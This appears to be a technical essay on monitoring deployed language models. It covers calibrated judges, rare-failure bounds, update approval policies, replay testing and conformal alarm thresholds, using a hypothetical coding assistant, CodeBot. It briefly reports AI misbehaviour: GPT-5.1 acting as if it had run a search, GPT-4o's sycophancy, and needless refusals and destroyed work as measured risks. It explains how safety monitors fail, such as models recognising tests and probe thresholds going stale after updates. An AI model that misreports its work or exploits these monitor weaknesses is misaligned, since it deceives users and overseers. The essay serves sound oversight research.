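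An audited judge saves fewer human labels than one might hope. With as many false flags as in this example, the corrected estimate is noisier than an estimate from the 500 human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with people. In this example, the best weight would save about three labels in ten. In one of the paper's tests, a model's risk passed its limit at step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. Adding 15 judged answers for every human label brought it forward to about step 500.

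The judge can change as well. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had different judges score the same answers. Moving from a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to a 4-billion-parameter one in the same family raised accuracy on one dataset from 46% to 62%. Taking a majority of five votes from the smaller judge raised it only to 48%, because that judge kept making the same mistakes. A developer should keep the judge's version, prompt and scoring rules fixed, and have it regularly re-score a stored set of answers. Because the answers stay the same, a systematic shift in the scores must come from the judge.

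### The arithmetic of rare harms

In replayed coding sessions from inside OpenAI, GPT-5.5 misbehaved at the second-highest severity level about once in 10,000 cases. Showing that a system stays below such a rate takes a lot of testing. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

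$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Getting the bound below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without a failure. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and Kaur calculates that a model that fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts has a 95% chance of passing all of them.

30,000 trials are enough only if none of them produces a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing them all without one. After one failure, the total number of trials required rises to about 47,000.

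The trials also have to be independent. Ten variations on one template tend to fail together. If the correlation within each group of ten is 0.1, 30,000 prompts carry about as much information as 16,000 independent ones. Kaur counts a hundred probes as a single trial when an expert adapts each one to the last answer. Running each prompt only once can also be misleading. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that repeated runs exposed failures that one to three runs tended to miss, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

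Some methods estimate rare failure rates with fewer runs than direct measurement needs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied a model that occasionally compared secret tokens in a way that leaks information through timing. Two thousand runs typically showed no failures. The ALE method reverses the effect of the safety training until failures are common, measures the rate there and extrapolates back. With about 1,000 labelled runs, it could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. It needs the models' full token probabilities before and after the safety training, and reversing an ordinary update may not make failures more common in the same way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the worst prompts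 among 1,000 queries to a deployment of 100,000 queries. Both methods produce forecasts that depend on a trend continuing beyond the data.

Suppose CodeBot gets a new checkpoint every five hours. Running 30,000 trials on each checkpoint would require nearly two trials per second, which is feasible for automated tests. Labelling the trials by hand, at two minutes each, would take 1,000 hours per checkpoint.

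The obvious alternative is to pool the trials. About 34 checkpoints go live in a week, and 1,000 clean trials on each make 34,000. If checkpoint $i$ has failure rate $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ of the $n$ trials, then

$$\Pr(\text{no failures}) = \prod_i (1-p_i)^{n_i} \le e^{-n\bar p},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average rate, weighted by trials. So the 3/n rule still holds for the average, which is below about 1 in 11,000. But users have only the latest checkpoint, and its own 1,000 trials bound its rate at just 1 in 333. If the first 33 never failed and the last failed once in 1,000 times, the whole week would still have a 37% chance of looking clean. The average would be well within the limit and the checkpoint in use ten times over it.

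The pooled figure applies to the latest checkpoint only if updates barely change the failure rate, which is in doubt. Ameur and colleagues therefore exclude updates and mixtures of agents from their guarantee on the results of repeated audits. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the risk to vary, but they bound only the running risk, which is an average over everything so far.

### A specification for CodeBot

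The specification below uses invented figures. Each baseline belongs to the release checkpoint, together with its system prompt, settings and an empty memory.

| Harm | An output scores 1 if | Test inputs | Baseline | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | the code has a hole on a fixed list | ordinary requests | 2.0% (40 of 2,000) | baseline + 1 point |
| Insecure C and C++ | the code has a hole on the same list | ordinary C and C++ requests | 3.0% (30 of 1,000) | baseline + 2 points |
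| Help with malware | it contains working malicious code | 500 hard prompts | 3.0% (15 of 500) | baseline + 3 points |
| Needless refusals | CodeBot refuses | 500 legitimate security requests | 4.0% (20 of 500) | baseline + 4 points |
| Destroyed work | CodeBot deletes or overwrites work that the user had not asked it to touch | agent tasks in a sandbox | 0 of 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The refusals are there because the training that made models safer in earlier experiments also made them turn down harmless requests.

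The developer accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year, or 1% for each row. In the first four rows, half of that 1% covers error in the baseline and half covers error in monitoring. The upper bound on the baseline for insecure code is then just under 3%, so an alarm requires evidence that the risk is above about 4%. CodeBot's risk could stay at 3.5%, which is over its limit, and probably never set off an alarm. Labelling more of the release checkpoint's answers would narrow the gap between the limit and the level that triggers an alarm.

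The first four baselines take 4,000 human labels, or about 670 hours at ten minutes each. After release, an automatic judge scores 10,000 ordinary answers a week, and reviewers spend 50 hours a week labeling 300 answers: 200 random ordinary ones, 50 more in C and C++, and 50 from the two fixed prompt sets. Measuring destroyed work needs no human labels, because a script can compare the files before and after each task. Each checkpoint runs 1,000 sandbox tasks, which is enough to bound its rate of destroyed work at 0.3% but not to show that it meets the ceiling.

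The developer keeps the release checkpoint's answers as well as its scores, so that someone can rescore the answers if the list of security holes or the judge changes.

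## Deciding whether an update may go live

CodeBot's specification limits how far each risk may rise above its level in the release checkpoint. The developer can judge whether a new checkpoint meets those limits only from a sample of its answers. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, treat each decision about whether to approve an update as a statistical test. They wrote about diagnostic software, after the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update it under a plan agreed in advance. Their policies depend only on a model's measured performance, so a developer could use them for a language model too.

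### Non-inferior, superior and acceptable

A statistical test starts from an assumption, which the tester rejects only when the data would be very unlikely if the assumption were true. In a non-inferiority test, the assumption is that the new version is worse than a reference version by more than a stated margin. In a superiority test, the assumption is that the new version is no better than the reference. When there is too little data, an update fails either test, whereas CodeBot's alarm does not go off.

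Suppose the current checkpoint has a 2% risk of insecure code, the margin is one percentage point, and the test has a 5% chance of passing an update that is worse by exactly that margin. An update with the same risk as the current checkpoint then has an 80% chance of passing if reviewers label about 2,400 answers from each version. Showing that an update lowered the risk from 2% to 1.8% would take about 58,000 answers from each version. A developer who demanded proof of improvement on every measure would therefore block most small improvements.

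Feng and colleagues require proof of improvement on only one measure. With $m_k(f)$ for the score of version $f$ on measure $k$ (higher is better) and $\varepsilon_k$ for the margin, an update from $f$ to $f'$ is acceptable if

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad\text{and}\qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one } k.$$

Suppose a diagnostic model has a sensitivity of 80% (the share of sick patients it flags) and a specificity of 80% (the share of healthy patients it clears), and the margin for a decline in either is five points. An update that raises sensitivity to 84% and lowers specificity to 77% is acceptable, but it would be rejected if specificity fell to 74%, which is outside the margin. An improvement is required because manufacturers have sometimes changed products only to extend a patent or to make it harder for competitors to compare against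 them.

### How small losses add up

If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved, the drugs can gradually get worse. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen much faster in software. If each version of CodeBot is allowed to be one percentage point riskier than the last, ten approved updates can raise the risk from 2% to 12%. With a new checkpoint every five hours, that could happen in about two days.

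Ten updates that each raise the risk by a full percentage point are unlikely to all pass, because an update exactly at the margin passes only 5% of the time. Smaller increases are more likely to accumulate. With 2,400 labelled answers from each version, an update that raises the risk from 2% to 2.3% passes about half the time, and ten increases of that size would take the risk to 5%.

Requiring each update to improve one measure doesn't prevent overall performance from declining over several updates. In one of their simulations, Feng and colleagues had a manufacturer propose versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, swapping the measures each time. Each update is acceptable on its own, but after two updates both measures are 1.25 points lower.

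Mistaken approvals accumulate with the number of tests, just as false alarms do. If each of 20 harmful updates has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A developer who keeps submitting variations of a harmful update will probably get one approved eventually, even without meaning to.

### Comparing with the original or with the current version

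Two simple policies differ only in the reference version, the one an update is compared with. The policy that Feng and colleagues call Reset compares each update with the version now in use and requires it to be acceptable at a 5% error level. This allows bio-creep, a gradual decline over successive updates, because the reference gets worse along with the system.

Their Baseline policy compares every update with the original version. This prevents small losses from adding up to a large fall below the starting point, but it doesn't protect later gains. If a model has improved from 70% to 80% on both measures, an update that takes it back to 71% still passes.

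### Budgets for bad approvals

The other two policies count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. One limits the bad approval count (BAC), meaning the expected number of bad approvals in a sliding window of time. It works like this:

1. The developer proposes a version and assigns its test an error level, which is the chance that a bad version passes.
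2. The test compares the proposal with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. A proposal has to pass each comparison to reach the next, so each can use the full error level.
3. If the data are inconclusive, the developer can repeat the test as more arrive, up to a maximum waiting time. The error level covers all the repeats together. If another version wins approval in the meantime, the proposal has to pass a comparison with that one as well.
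4. The error levels of all tests in the window may add up to no more than a fixed budget. When a test leaves the window, its share becomes available again.

Feng and colleagues used an error budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 time steps. The chance of any bad approval in a window is then at most 20%, and 15 equal tests would each get an error level of about 1.3%. If the window were infinitely long, no share of the budget would ever become available again, and the error levels would shrink until almost no update could pass, a problem statisticians call alpha-death.

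The policy based on bad approval and benchmark ratios (BABR) lets a developer earn a larger budget by making real improvements. A version becomes a benchmark if it has won approval and has also passed a superiority test against the previous benchmark. The policy then limits

$$\frac{\text{expected bad approvals in the window}}{1 + \text{expected new benchmarks in the window}},$$

and applies a similar limit to benchmarks that are not really better. At a limit of 0.2, a manufacturer with no new benchmarks gets the same budget as under BAC, while one that averages two per window may have up to 0.6 expected bad approvals. The formula counts benchmarks because approvals would be easy to inflate. A manufacturer could switch back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

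### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues compared the policies on simulated diagnostic models, with a margin of five points and 50 runs per setting. The table shows sensitivity; specificity followed a similar pattern.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse: final version | Proposals improve, then fall and recover: final version | Retraining on growing data: average over time | Large improvements: average over time |
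|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

When the proposed updates slowly got worse, Reset approved about nine over 200 time steps and lost seven points of sensitivity. BAC and BABR each approved about one and lost one point. In the second setting, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten-step declines and recoveries. Baseline approved about 42 updates, including many during the declines, because nearly every proposal was better than the weak original model.

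BAC and BABR delay improvements. In the last two settings, every policy that allowed updates ended with almost the same accuracy, but the stricter ones took longer, so patients spent more time with an inferior model. Reset also did slightly better than BAC and BABR in the second setting. The budgets are most useful when many proposed updates are slightly harmful, which a developer may not know in advance.

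### The same choice in language-model systems

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies systems that improve by rewriting their own prompts. Under its rule, an update must beat the current version's average score by a set margin, and no task category may score more than a tolerance $\eta$ below an anchor. The anchor can be the category's score in the current version, the starting version, or the best version so far.

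If the anchor is the starting version's score and every measurement is accurate to within $\bar\varepsilon$, a category can never fall more than $\eta + 2\bar\varepsilon$ below that score, however many updates go live. With the current version as the anchor, $k$ updates can lower a category's score by up to $k\eta$. Comparing the average with the current version's also fixes part of Baseline's weakness, because an update can't pass if it loses an overall gain made by earlier updates.

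In simulations with six task categories and strong conflicts between them, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 20–58% of runs when the anchor was the current version. This happened in under 1% of runs when the anchor was the starting version or each category's best score. With the starting version as the anchor, however, the average score rose 13–20 points less than when an update only had to raise the average. At least one category also fell more than 20 points below its own best score in up to 66% of runs with that anchor, compared with at most 2% when the anchor was the best score.

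Hamm and Zhang also had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rewrite the system prompt it used for six kinds of maths problem. Without a check on each category, 13 of 30 runs at some point used a prompt that left a category more than 20 points below its starting score. In one run, an edit raised the average score from 39% to 61% but lowered the geometry score from 29% to 8%. All 13 runs had recovered by the final prompt, so testing only that prompt would have missed the losses. None of the 45 runs with an anchor had such a loss, including the 15 anchored to the current version. Those 15 accepted only about four edits each, too few for losses to build up, so the evidence against that anchor comes from the proof and the simulations.

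The limits in CodeBot's specification all refer to the release checkpoint, so they already work like a starting anchor. If insecure code later drops to 1%, the developer could lower the limit from 3% to 2% to protect the gain. It would be wise to confirm the 1% on fresh answers first, because a lucky sample could lead to a limit that no later version can meet.

### An error budget for the system's whole life

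The BAC budget refills, so over several years bad approvals are still likely. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead limit the chance of ever accepting an update that fails to improve the system. With a lifetime budget $\delta$, the $k$-th test gets the error level

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\alpha_k = \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. CodeBot would reach its 34th test by the end of its first week, at a level of about 0.004%.

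Good updates are then less likely to pass. Wu and colleagues calculated how often an update would pass if it wins 55% of head-to-head comparisons with the current version and the test can use at most 512 comparisons. It would pass 29% of the time at a 5% significance level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would pass it less than 15% of the time at that stricter level.

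In their synthetic trials, 3% to 4% of runs accepted at least one update by mistake when every update was tested at 5%, compared with 0.15% to 0.2% under the lifetime budget. But nearly all the mistakes the budget prevented were updates that made no difference, and the systems improved less. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also gives each successive update a smaller share of one budget, and acknowledges that its method may keep rejecting updates indefinitely. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) spreads a single budget over every comparison that could arise on a reused test set.

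A lifetime budget therefore makes most sense for severe harms and infrequent updates. For CodeBot, the easiest way to save error budget may be to submit one checkpoint a week instead of 34, which would also leave far more labelled answers for each decision. The drawback is that more of the training feedback would be about an outdated model, which is why Cursor keeps its cycle short.

### When conditions change

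The guarantees of BAC and BABR assume that the population and the source of data stay constant. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when they change, using proposals that were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. The BAC policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, against 77% for the original model, because it had approved bad versions when they happened to look good. If the ranking of versions keeps changing, it is hard to tell which approvals were mistakes.

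In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) limits the average loss over time instead of counting bad approvals. The system may also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty $\delta$. In medicine, this could mean referring the patient to a human expert.

The method runs several approval strategies in parallel, from always abstaining to approving nearly everything. Each strategy $j$ has a weight $w_{t,j}$ at time $t$, which determines its influence on the deployed system. After each batch of labelled data, the method updates the weights according to

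$$w_{t+1,j} \propto w_{t,j}\, e^{-\lambda L_{t,j}},$$

where $L_{t,j}$ is the strategy's average loss on that batch and $\lambda$ sets how fast the weights change. Strategies that have done badly lose influence. If conditions change by no more than a known amount at each step, the developer can choose $\lambda$ so that the expected average loss stays below $\delta + \epsilon$, for a chosen margin $\epsilon$. This is a loose guarantee: in the simulations $\epsilon$ was $0.6\delta$, which allows an average loss 60% higher than that of never making a prediction.

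The results were better than the guarantee. In simulations, repeated testing did well when conditions were stable and badly when they shifted after each approval. A more cautious strategy did the opposite. Feng's method, which chose among 12 strategies, matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in all four settings.

Feng also used hospital records from 2009 to 2019 to predict deaths in intensive care. An unchanged model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every retrained model gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while Feng's method and repeated testing both averaged about 0.08. On ten years of Yelp reviews, repeated testing was best and Feng's method came close. In both cases a simpler policy did slightly better than Feng's method, but a manufacturer could not have known at the start which one would.

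The method needs correct labels at every step and tracks only one measure. It also needs a fallback with a known risk. CodeBot could hand a request to a human programmer, but it could not use the release checkpoint as this fallback, because that checkpoint's risk also changes as users' requests change.

### Offline tests and replayed conversations

All these policies need data on how an update behaves before it reaches every user. Developers can gather this data in stages, starting with offline tests on fixed sets of prompts, like the evaluations Cursor runs on each checkpoint. These tests are cheap to run and repeatable, and they work well for known harms and for severe ones that ordinary traffic seldom triggers. However, they miss harms that nobody thought to test for, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy, and models can often distinguish them from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2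 classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

The next stage is to replay past conversations using the new model, as Williams and colleagues did. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this method Deployment Simulation. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests. Automated graders then estimate how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. In a retrospective check, the audit would have caught GPT-5.1 using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. That was the only new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, so there is little evidence on how many others the audit would miss.

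Williams and colleagues report 92% accuracy for predicting the direction of a change. That figure comes from the 12 correct predictions out of 13 mentioned earlier, which cover only changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Each prediction concerns one kind of disallowed content in one of three releases. With smaller changes included, replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases (74%), and hard prompts did so in 16. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so 74% is the better guide to how often a forecast will be right, although mistakes about small changes matter less.

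Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. They made even those forecasts after the release, because they had improved the method in the meantime. The only mistake among the 13 was for GPT-5.2, where replay predicted that sexual content would fall by about a third, but it rose by about two thirds.

OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. This is too imprecise for CodeBot's limit on insecure code, which allows a rise of only half the baseline. Replaying the same conversations with the current version as well and comparing the results should cancel out some of the error caused by differences between the replay software and the real product.

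Replay can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and because it generates only one answer per conversation, it doesn't show how users would respond. Replay is also harder for agents, since an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, when a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

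### Shadow running and gradual release

In shadow running, the new version receives a copy of live requests, but users see only the current version's answers. This can reveal crashes, delays and serving bugs under real load and on current requests. Comparing both versions on the same requests also requires fewer labels. If each version has a 2% risk, and on 1% of requests one fails and the other doesn't, the non-inferiority test described earlier needs about 620 answers from each version instead of 2,400. But the developer has to generate a second set of answers and block duplicate actions, such as sending an email twice. Nobody reacts to the hidden answers, so shadow running can't show what the new version would learn from users or what they would learn to ask of it.

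To measure how an update performs in live use, the developer has to give it to a small share of users, ideally in an A/B test with users assigned at random. Comparing this week's results with last week's would be less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation in misbehaviour rates during one model's release was larger than the typical difference between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of it. If the system has memory, each user should stay with one version throughout, so that the system's memories of that user don't mix the effects of both versions.

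Testing an update on a small share of traffic limits how many people it can harm, but it also limits the evidence. If CodeBot gives 100,000 answers in five hours, a 1% share is 1,000 answers, and the chance that they include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers is about 10%. A short trial also misses harms that develop slowly, and a harmful update can do well in a trial that measures only user satisfaction, as happened with GPT-4o.

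Full release finally exposes the update to rare requests, small groups of users and determined attackers, and by then any harm can reach everyone. The developer therefore needs to keep the previous version ready. Rolling back GPT-4o took about 24 hours. In that time, a system that updates every five hours would produce four or five more checkpoints. Each would be trained partly on conversations with the faulty version or its successors, and the developer would have to withdraw those checkpoints too.

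## Setting alarm thresholds and limits on new behaviour

Some harmful answers will get past even good release tests, so a developer also needs protection while the system runs. A monitor can score each answer and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The developer can also limit how much more often a new version does something than a trusted older version did. Labelled data can help the developer set the alarm threshold or the limit so that risk stays below a stated level.

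### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that follow an answer as a model writes it. A second model, the verifier, gives a safety score after each step, which may be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$, and the system can then stop writing or ask a person to review the answer. A higher threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

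They set $\lambda$ by conformal risk control, which uses labelled calibration data to keep the expected loss on a new case at or below a chosen level $\epsilon$. Here the loss is 1 if the monitor flags a safe sequence and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ safe calibration sequences, of which the monitor flags a share $\hat R(\lambda)$, the developer picks

$$\hat\lambda = \max\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon\Big\}.$$

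The $1/(n+1)$ term treats the new case as a false alarm, because nobody has seen its scores yet. Suppose the developer has 199 safe sequences and wants at most 5% false alarms. If the monitor flags $k$ of the 199, the left-hand side is $(k+1)/200$, so $k$ can be at most 9.

The lowest score in each sequence decides whether the alarm goes off. Ranking the 199 lowest scores and setting the threshold at the tenth from the bottom leaves nine below it. If a new safe sequence comes from the same source, its lowest score is equally likely to land in any of 200 places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in one of the bottom ten places, which has a 10/200, or 5%, chance of happening.

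Even a verifier that gave random scores would meet the same limit on false alarms, but it would miss about 95% of harmful answers. A developer who cares more about missed detections can calibrate on harmful sequences instead and choose the lowest threshold that misses few enough of them. With 99 harmful sequences and a 5% limit, the monitor may miss at most 4. The same threshold also determines the false alarm rate, so the developer can't set that rate separately.

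The formula also sets a minimum amount of data. A 5% limit needs at least 19 examples, a 1% limit needs 99, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs 9,999.

### An average guarantee and a stricter one

Conformal risk control keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. If that set contains 199 safe sequences, the chosen threshold's true false-alarm rate has about a 46% chance of being above 5% and a 5% chance of being above roughly 7.8%.

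Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter method, which keeps the rate within the limit for all but a share $\delta$ of possible calibration sets. It uses an upper confidence bound $U$ on the false-alarm rate:

$$\hat\lambda = \max\{\lambda : U(\lambda, n, \delta) \le \epsilon\}.$$

With $\delta$ at 5%, an exact binomial bound lets the monitor flag only 4 of the 199 safe sequences instead of 9. This lowers the threshold, so the monitor catches fewer harmful answers. The stricter method also needs more data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent safe examples. Gao had only 23 for a web-browsing agent, so no threshold qualified and the monitor had to stay off.

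The developer also has to decide what counts as one example. A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, so a 5% false alarm rate per step would mean a much higher rate for the whole sequence. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this by counting a whole sequence as one example. But an agent may produce many sequences during one task, and a reviewer investigating the alarms will care about the rate per task. In that case the developer should calibrate on whole tasks.

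### How much the monitors caught

Schirmer and colleagues first used their monitors to detect wrong solutions to maths problems from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. A 7-billion-parameter verifier model scored each step of a solution. Both ways of setting the threshold kept false alarms within their limits, and when the monitors caught a wrong solution, they did so about halfway through on average. A more complex method, which trains a separate statistical model for each step, sometimes caught more wrong solutions but took much longer to do so. One version also exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral.

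The quality of the verifier mattered more than the statistical method. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra compute to collect. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitors caught only around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% with the verifier.

Their tests on harmful conversations gave a similar result. On one dataset, the verifier had been trained on data of the same kind, and the monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers. The other dataset contained conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies over several turns. There the verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, and the monitors always caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the limit on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the guarantee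 would have thought the monitors worked equally well on both.

### Thresholds that go stale

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration data and the new cases come from the same source. That assumption can fail even if the model stays the same. Gao set thresholds for a tool-using agent so that false alarms would affect at most 10% of tasks, but the rates on new tasks were 18.7% and 20.0%. Chance alone would produce a rate as high as 18.7% in fewer than 2 of 1,000 such tests.

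A threshold can also fail when the model is updated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to flag harmful requests. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests, then used the same probe and threshold on a later version of the model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

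The largest increase in the false alarm rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when an instruction-tuned assistant replaced the Mistral 7B base model. An update from one Mistral assistant to the next cut false alarms by more than 90%, but it also reduced the share of harmful requests that the probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%. Missing harmful requests is the more dangerous failure, because an operator who sees fewer alarms may think that things are going well.

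AUROC, a common measure of monitor quality, did not reveal either failure. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, and it changed by at most 0.0058 in the 18 comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores does, but more harmless requests cross the threshold.

Larger updates seem to change the false-alarm rate more. The largest increases came from turning a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Four smaller updates, which each added one stage of training to an existing assistant, changed the rate by at most about 22%. A single CodeBot update would probably change it less, but the changes could add up over a week.

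Resetting the threshold takes little work for these probes. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless requests through the new model and chose a new threshold from the scores. This brought false alarms back to the target in all nine comparisons in the first part of their study, without new labels. Harmless requests can't show how many harmful ones the probe still catches, so the developer also needs a stored set of harmful requests.

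Sometimes an update also damages a probe's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on two open models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 0.8–3.3% after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes by learning a map from the new model's internal activity back to the old model's. But when Shire and Kim tried a repair of this type, one version left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. A developer who repairs a probe this way should also reset its threshold.

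The probe's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it still works. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added artificial drift to the internal representations that a toxicity classifier takes as input. The classifier then did no better than chance, but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. Because the drift was artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often real updates cause this kind of failure.

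A monitor that reads CodeBot's answers rather than its internal activity depends less on one set of weights, but it is harder to recalibrate. Labels on harmless requests remain valid after an update, but somebody has to label the new version's answers.

### Leaving room for the next update

A developer could widen the threshold in advance to allow for an update's effect, instead of waiting for new labels. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) does this for controllers that steer robots and other machines. Such a controller predicts how the machine will move and keeps a safety margin in case the prediction is wrong. The developer can calibrate the margin from past prediction errors, but a new margin makes the machine move differently, which changes the errors. In one example, a controller was always safe while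 the calibration data were being collected but always unsafe once it used the resulting margin.

Their correction starts from $q_j$, the error threshold calibrated on controller $j$, and adds a bound $M_{j+1}$ on how much the update could increase the error in any run. The next margin $r_{j+1}$ has to satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + M_{j+1}.$$

Suppose calibration shows that at least 90% of runs have an error of at most 2.0, and the update can add at most 0.3 to the error. A margin of 2.3 then covers at least 90% of runs with the new controller.

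Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, where the margin was supposed to cover the error in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated only once covered 66.8%. Recalibrating after every update, without the correction, covered 87.2%, and the corrected margin covered 99.8%. The robot avoided the obstacles with all three methods, even though the two uncorrected margins fell short of their statistical guarantee. The corrected margin was wider than it needed to be to meet the 90% target.

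The bound $M_{j+1}$ comes from knowing how sharply the machine and its controller can react to a small change. Nobody has a comparable bound for a language model, where one update could turn a refusal into working malware. CodeBot's developer would therefore do better to label a fresh sample of answers, or to keep adjusting the threshold as labels arrive, as in adaptive conformal inference. The circular dependence could still arise, because a new threshold changes which answers users see, and CodeBot's next version learns from their reactions.

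### Limiting how far a new version can depart from a trusted one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, restrict the new version's behaviour directly. They work with policies, meaning the probabilities with which a system chooses each possible output for a given input. Their method combines a trusted policy $\pi_0$ with a new and untested policy $\pi_t$:

1. The developer collects labelled outputs from the trusted policy, whose risk must be no higher than the limit $\alpha$.
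2. For each output, the developer calculates the likelihood ratio $\pi_t(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)$, which is how many times likelier the new policy is to produce output $a$ for input $x$.
3. A cap $\beta$ limits this ratio. Any output whose ratio is above the cap has its probability cut to $\beta$ times its probability under the trusted policy. The developer then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

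$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

4. Starting from a very low cap, which reproduces the trusted policy, the developer raises $\beta$ in small steps. At each step, the developer estimates the capped policy's risk by reweighting the trusted policy's labelled outputs, and adds one imaginary output with the worst possible loss. The search ends at the last cap before the estimate exceeds $\alpha$.
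5. At run time, the system drafts an output from the new policy and accepts it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$. If it rejects the draft, it tries again.

Step 5 is called rejection sampling. It produces outputs with the capped probabilities without anyone having to calculate the probability of every possible output.

Suppose users ask CodeBot for a login page, and it can either use a standard library, which is always secure, or write its own code, which is insecure 20% of the time. The developer wants the risk of insecure code to be at most 5%.

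| | Uses the library | Writes its own code | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted version | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| New version without a cap | 60% | 40% | 8% |
| New version with a cap of 2 | 75% | 25% | 5% |

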